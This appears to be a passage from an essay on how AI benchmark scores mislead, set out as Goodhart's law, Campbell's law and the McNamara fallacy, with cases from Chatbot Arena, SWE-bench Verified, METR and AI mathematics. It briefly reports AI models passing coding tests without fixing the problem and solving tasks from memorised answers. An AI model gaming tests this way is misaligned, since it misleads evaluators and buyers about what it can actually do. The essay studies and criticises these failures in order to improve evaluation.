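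Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Nobody can write down the true goal in full, so nobody can know how heavy the tail of the error is. That uncertainty is a good reason to check winning systems by other means, but it doesn't show that the tail is heavy. The theorems also describe what happens as selection becomes unlimited, and we can't tell from them how close any actual developer is to the point where selection starts to do harm.

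### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The number 27 in the example comes from a real case. Chatbot Arena shows visitors two anonymous answers to their prompt, asks which is better, and calculates ratings from the votes. Singh and colleagues examined data on two million of these comparisons and 243 models. They found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many variants in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. Between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, the site had 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

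The two sides disagree about how much this helps. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice but report the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that they chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. Its own simulation, which starts from real votes, gives a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and the gain disappears as new votes come in. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also points out that the variants may really differ in quality. Helping a developer find the variant with the highest m is part of what a benchmark is for. Only the part of the gain that comes from e is a bias, and Singh and colleagues' simulation doesn't separate it from the part that comes from m.

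LMArena seems to be right that the simulation exaggerates the gain from luck. Its reply to the test with identical copies is weaker. It says the two scores are within each other's margins of error, so there is no evidence of a real difference. But the copies were identical by design, and a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from this noise. Four other models ranked between the two copies, so even an 11-point difference might move a model up a place or two.

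New votes also remove only chance errors. If a variant does well because visitors to the site enjoy its chatty style, later visitors will probably enjoy it too, and the score will still overstate the variant's general quality. Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so they could not determine how much Meta gained. LMArena has said that if more than 10 models were in private testing at once, it will mark a model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive.

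### Whether the ranking survives

Many researchers can accept inflated scores because they only want to know which system is better. Koyejo, who also worked on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, makes this argument in *Compass and certificate*. The best evidence for it comes from ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs that researchers had reused for years. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new set of test images. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it but stayed in almost the same order. The new images were also harder, so the drop doesn't measure inflation alone.

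Rankings survive when inflation is about the same for every system. If A is truly better than B, their scores come out in the wrong order only if

inflation(B) − inflation(A) > m(A) − m(B)

This condition has the same form as the one for the hospital's mistake, with inflation in place of u, and unequal pressure can easily satisfy it. Suppose one developer's candidates have an average quality of 0 and the developer publishes the best of 27, while a rival enters a single model with m = 2. The first developer's expected score is 2.8 and the rival's is 2.0, although the first developer's model has an expected quality of only 1.4. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models likewise ranked above a stronger one.

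Koyejo accepts this limit and adds that rankings can also fail when some developers train for a test more than others do, when systems collect points without completing the task, or when a benchmark becomes so easy that the best systems all score near the top. Even with a correct ranking, a hospital would know only which note-writing system is the most accurate, not whether any of them is accurate enough to use.

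### What pressure does to the unmeasured part

Pressure can damage s, but it can also lower u while the score remains perfectly accurate. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) explains why by looking at how employers should pay people who do several kinds of work. A worker divides limited effort between tasks, but the employer can measure only some of them. When the measured tasks pay more, the worker gives up more money by spending time on the others, and so does less of them. The paper's example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores and who therefore neglects curiosity and creative thinking. When the neglected work matters enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

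Suppose the developer of a medical note-writing assistant has ten weeks. Let m be the square root of the weeks spent on accuracy, and u the square root of the weeks spent on everything else, such as making the assistant flag its doubts. An even split makes m and u about 2.2 each, for a total value of about 4.5. If hospitals buy on the accuracy score alone, the developer might spend nine weeks on accuracy and one on the rest. Then m rises to 3, u falls to 1, and the total drops to 4. The development process has become worse, as Campbell's law predicts, but Goodhart's law has not operated, because the score still equals m and measures accuracy exactly. Goodhart's law operates without Campbell's when a developer picks the luckiest of 27 finished models, because the score becomes misleading although nobody has changed how they build models.

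Pressure can therefore make the McNamara fallacy more harmful. The first hospital was unlucky that the assistant with the higher score had the worse u. Once developers compete on the score, the systems with the highest scores will tend to be those whose developers took the most effort away from u. A buyer who ignores u is then more likely to choose badly. But the fallacy doesn't require pressure, since a buyer can ignore u as soon as a benchmark exists.

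Effort on one task doesn't always take effort away from another. A more accurate note-writer may also be better at recognising when it is unsure, so rewarding m could raise u as well. The results of Desai and colleagues make such a rise in u more plausible for other capabilities than for safety.

### Whether validity already includes Campbell's law

Some theorists would treat these effects as part of validity rather than give them a separate law. In his 1989 chapter *Validity*, the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that anyone who validates a test must consider the consequences of using it. Jacobs and Wallach follow him in listing consequences as one of their seven aspects of construct validity. On this view, if teachers drill pupils on a test's questions because the school rewards high scores, that counts against the test's validity. Campbell's law then becomes a prediction that a score's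 validity declines as people rely on it more heavily.

Messick's position was narrower than this summary suggests. He counted bad consequences against a test's validity only when they came from a fault in the test, such as leaving out part of the construct or rewarding something irrelevant to it, so an accurate test could have regrettable effects and still be valid.

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden reject the whole approach in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature moves the mercury, and it remains valid even if someone uses it for a harmful purpose. They hold that the consequences of testing may matter a great deal, but as questions of ethics and policy rather than validity.

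If validity includes the consequences of using a test, Campbell's law becomes part of validity, and only two concepts remain to distinguish, validity and the McNamara fallacy. The practical advantage is that a designer defending a benchmark's validity must then consider what developers will do to raise the score. The disadvantage is that "invalid" then describes both a test that never measured reasoning and one that measured it until developers trained on the test.

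The causal view distinguishes the three ideas, but they can still occur together. When the Texarkana contractors taught the answers, pressure made the scores invalid, because differences in scores no longer came mainly from differences in learning. The view also has a drawback for AI evaluation. It requires "reasoning" or "safety" to be a real attribute that produces the scores, and the studies by Desai and colleagues and by Kearns give little assurance of that.

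Salaudeen and colleagues judge validity by the claims a score supports, so they don't need to settle whether such attributes exist. On this view, consequences matter to validity only when they change what the score is evidence for. The Texarkana test lost validity because a high score no longer showed that a pupil had learned much. The note-writer's accuracy score stayed valid even after the developer neglected everything else, and the resulting loss appeared only in u.

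## Telling the three apart in coding and mathematics

When a score seems to have misled someone, three questions help to find the cause:

1. Did the score support the claim before anyone tried to raise it? If not, the benchmark lacked construct validity from the start.
2. Has pressure changed what the score means? If so, Goodhart's law has operated.
3. Does the decision leave out something that matters and that no score covers? If so, whoever made it committed the McNamara fallacy.

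The table answers these questions for three versions of the hospital's choice between note-writing assistants. Only one thing goes wrong in each.

| What happens | Sound at first? | Changed by pressure? | Decision ignores u? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark measures accuracy well, but the buyer ignores how often doctors sign drafts unread. | Yes | No | Yes | McNamara fallacy |
| The benchmark gives longer notes higher marks, accurate or not. The buyer also asks how doctors use the drafts. | No | No | No | Poor construct validity |
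| The benchmark measures accuracy well until developers train on its recordings. The buyer also asks how doctors use the drafts. | Yes | Yes | No | Goodhart's law |

Campbell's law covers the neglect of other work. The second question does not detect this harm, because the score can stay accurate. A buyer can find it only by looking at what the score leaves out.

Real cases are harder to sort, because several failures can occur at once.

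### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each comes from a real bug report or change request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. An AI model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a change. Tests hidden from the model then check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks from an older benchmark after engineers reviewed 1,699 of its tasks, three to a task, for unfair tests and vague instructions.

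Companies quoted the score in their model releases for the next 18 months. OpenAI then stopped reporting it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details that the instructions never mentioned, such as the function name "get_annotation". In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the instructions did not describe. One such task came from a change that fixed three problems, but its instructions described only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

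These are failures of construct validity. The faulty tests were there at release, so the score would have been wrong even if nobody had gamed them. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model found hard, but it amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%. If nobody could pass those 82 fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, close to the 80.9% that the best model had already reached.

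GPT-5.2 did solve 31 tasks of this kind that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the instructions did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the project involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each could reproduce the original fix or details of the instructions word for word on some tasks.

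The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, about as much as the record had risen in the previous six months. Contamination certainly occurred, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 31 tasks GPT-5.2 solved from memory, or how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, so the effect on the scores is unknown.

Contamination counts as pressure here because training on the answers tends to raise the score, even if nobody intends to cheat. The fixes were in public code that companies use for training anyway, so some models may have had inflated scores the first time they were tested. Unlike a task with a faulty test, a contaminated task can still be fair to a model that wasn't trained on the answer.

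The two problems push scores in opposite directions, but they also combine. When a test requires a name that the instructions don't give, the most reliable way for a model to pass is to remember it. Once models can solve nearly all the fair tasks, further gains will increasingly depend on what they remember.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported how maintainers, the people who run these projects, judged the models' work. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. All but 31 of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted. They did not know which changes came from AI.

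The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would count as reaching 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the automated tests.

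Maintainers rejected some changes because they did not fix the reported problem, some because they broke other code, and some because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A change that passes without fixing the problem is a validity failure, because the score is supposed to count fixed problems. Clumsy code is harder to classify because the answer depends on what a company says the score shows. Clumsiness belongs to u if the claim is only about how many bugs a model can fix, but it counts against the claim's validity if the claim is about how much of a team's work a model can take over.

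Pressure might also have caused part of the gap. If developers had trained models to pass tests at the expense of good code, the gap should be wider for newer models. METR's estimates are very weak evidence of this. The gap widened by an estimated 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5) across all models, and by 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1) among models that were the best available when they came out.

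The study has other limits. Each model had one attempt and, unlike a human programmer, could not revise its work in response to comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model tested was from late 2025, and current ones are much stronger. The reviews covered only 95 of the 500 tasks. But METR also asked maintainers not to penalise changes for lacking new tests, which favoured the models.

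METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how often the tests reject good work. METR's 31 changes that had failed the tests covered 27 tasks, and maintainers found a valid change for only one of those tasks. OpenAI found faults in 82 of 138 tasks, probably partly because it chose tasks a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are one cause of such failures. The two also examined different things, since a test that could reject good code may still have been right to reject the code in a particular case.

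Neither study shows anyone committing the McNamara fallacy, which requires a decision. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model, but the officers may well have considered other things too. Ganhotra also imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. This director's main mistake is to conclude more from the score than it supports. A director who commits the McNamara fallacy might hear from the team that the model's code takes too long to review, but buy the model anyway because review time has no score.

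### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 after another audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

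If models could not pass any of the broken tasks, the highest possible score would be 73% by the researchers' count or 66% by the engineers'. The best score was 80.3%, so models were passing many of them, partly because some tests accepted incomplete fixes. But the engineers named this as the most common fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark, and the best score was 14 points above their 66% limit. Models therefore also passed some of the other broken tasks, by luck, good guesses or memory. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, it attached a warning about memorisation to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score.

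### Solved problems and mathematical understanding

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the field's highest prize, issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists object to AI companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warn that mass-producing answers could damage the field.

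This complaint fits Goodhart's law if solved problems used to be good evidence of understanding. The medallists say they were, and the history mostly supports them. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) gives some exceptions. In the 1970s mathematicians proved the four colour theorem, about colouring maps, by having a computer check thousands of cases. A more recent computer proof takes up 200 terabytes. People could know that these theorems were true without gaining much insight into why.

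In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) explains how pressure to solve problems can weaken solved problems as a measure of mathematical progress. A mathematician who solved a hard problem usually also developed new techniques, trained students and contributed to textbooks, so progress on one of these goals could stand for progress on the others. Tao expects the goals to diverge when AI companies, which gain publicity from solving problems, pursue that goal alone. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) adds that current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, and that an impenetrable solution is hardly progress at all. These claims are expert testimony, and nobody has a measure of understanding with which to test them.

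The same count of solved problems can still be good evidence for another claim. If a company wants to show that its model can prove hard theorems, proving famous ones is a good way to do it, especially when software has checked the proofs. The company may want publicity while mathematicians want insight, but none of the three concepts describes that conflict of goals. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the mathematician M. Levent Doğan remarks that there was never much reason to expect corporations to share mathematicians' purposes. Doğan also points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. Pressure on this proxy is therefore older than AI.

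The declaration also criticizes companies for rushing out announcements before anyone has properly written up the ideas or credited earlier work. This is closer to Campbell's law. A company that gains most by being first has less reason to spend time on explanations and citations, like the teacher in Holmström and Milgrom's model who neglects curiosity to raise test scores. The proof itself can still be correct. Failing to credit other people's work is also unethical, regardless of its effect on any measure.

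The medallists also worry about students and about how mathematicians pass ideas on to one another. These belong to u, and ignoring them would be the McNamara fallacy. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) fears that outsiders will think proof-generating machines have made mathematicians obsolete. A university that closed its mathematics department for this reason would be treating teaching and explanation as worthless because it had counted only the solved problems. The declaration gives no example of anyone making such a decision.

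### Two replies to the medallists

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But in the other reply that Proofs and Prompts published, Nguyen argues that what counts as understanding changes over time. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and some human proofs are too long for any one person to understand in full. Nguyen therefore sees verified machine proofs as another tool for mathematicians, and compares the change to satellite navigation, which made an old and difficult skill unnecessary.

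Nguyen is right that a theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof, but the comparison with navigation is less convincing. Sailors wanted to know their position, which satellites provide, but the dispute here is about whether mathematicians mainly want the answer.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, questions whether solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians. Some mainly want understanding and solve problems to get it, while others mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means. Gowers places himself in the second group and does not want to tell its members that their temperament is wrong. He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem,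 but discovered a useful fact about sequences on the way.

If Gowers is right, Goodhart's law applies to only part of the dispute. A person who wants a problem solved for its own sake gets what they want when an AI system solves it, because the solution isn't a proxy for anything else. But problem-solvers also need readable explanations and well-trained colleagues, so they still have reason to worry about what companies neglect.

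### Remedies

A buyer who has neglected something needs other kinds of evidence and someone to weigh it. A software company, for example, can ask its own programmers to review a few dozen changes from each tool. In mathematics, Tao suggests that people should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a computer has verified the proof. Reviewers can also be wrong, as when METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their projects had adopted.

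When a benchmark has poor validity, its designers can narrow the claim or repair the tasks, but they must then test the benchmark again. Retesting matters because three engineers had checked every task in SWE-bench Verified and still missed at least 82 faulty ones. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an "audit trail" showing what reviewers removed, what unstated requirements the tests contain and how the designers checked for leaks. Under this proposal, leaderboards would also give a second score for any cleaner set of tasks. OpenAI published the totals from its audits but not the verdict on each task, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores without the broken tasks.

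When developers are under pressure to raise scores, evaluators need tests that developers have not seen, that vary, or that change over time. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, collects problems whose solutions the contributors know but have never posted online. Each system gets one attempt, and experts judge its answers for correctness and clarity. In the second batch, in June 2026, seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one of four systems. But with only ten problems, one lucky answer raises a system's result by ten percentage points.

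These remedies can conflict, because scoring a neglected quality helps buyers notice it but also gives developers a new target. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores whether code is good enough to merge, using criteria written by maintainers. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports results for six models on both this version and the previous one. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on both, with 54.6% on the old version and 45.5% on the new one. SWE-2 fell from third place (50.0%) to last (23.9%). Lower scores are expected, since the new tasks are larger and the standards stricter. SWE-2's steep fall might mean that its training suited the old version too closely or that the harder tasks exposed a real weakness, and the scores don't show which.

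Mathematicians would face the same difficulty if they adopted Sanderson's proposal to give academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show how someone could have thought of an idea. Sanderson accepts that these are harder to verify than proofs. Tao warns that exposition can also be over-optimised. A human author's awkward remarks and unusually careful passages often show readers which parts are hard. If an AI system polishes them away, the resulting proof can be easy to read but hard to learn from.

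Hidden tasks are harder to train on, but they are also harder for outsiders to validate. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, against 68.5% for the previous model. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI disclosed nothing about how it had chosen or checked the tasks. METR could examine SWE-bench Verified because its tasks were public, but this also made contamination hard to avoid. Designers can let independent reviewers inspect hidden tasks in confidence, or publish the tasks after using them. Publishing means writing new tasks for every round, and it also requires evidence that scores from different years are comparable.
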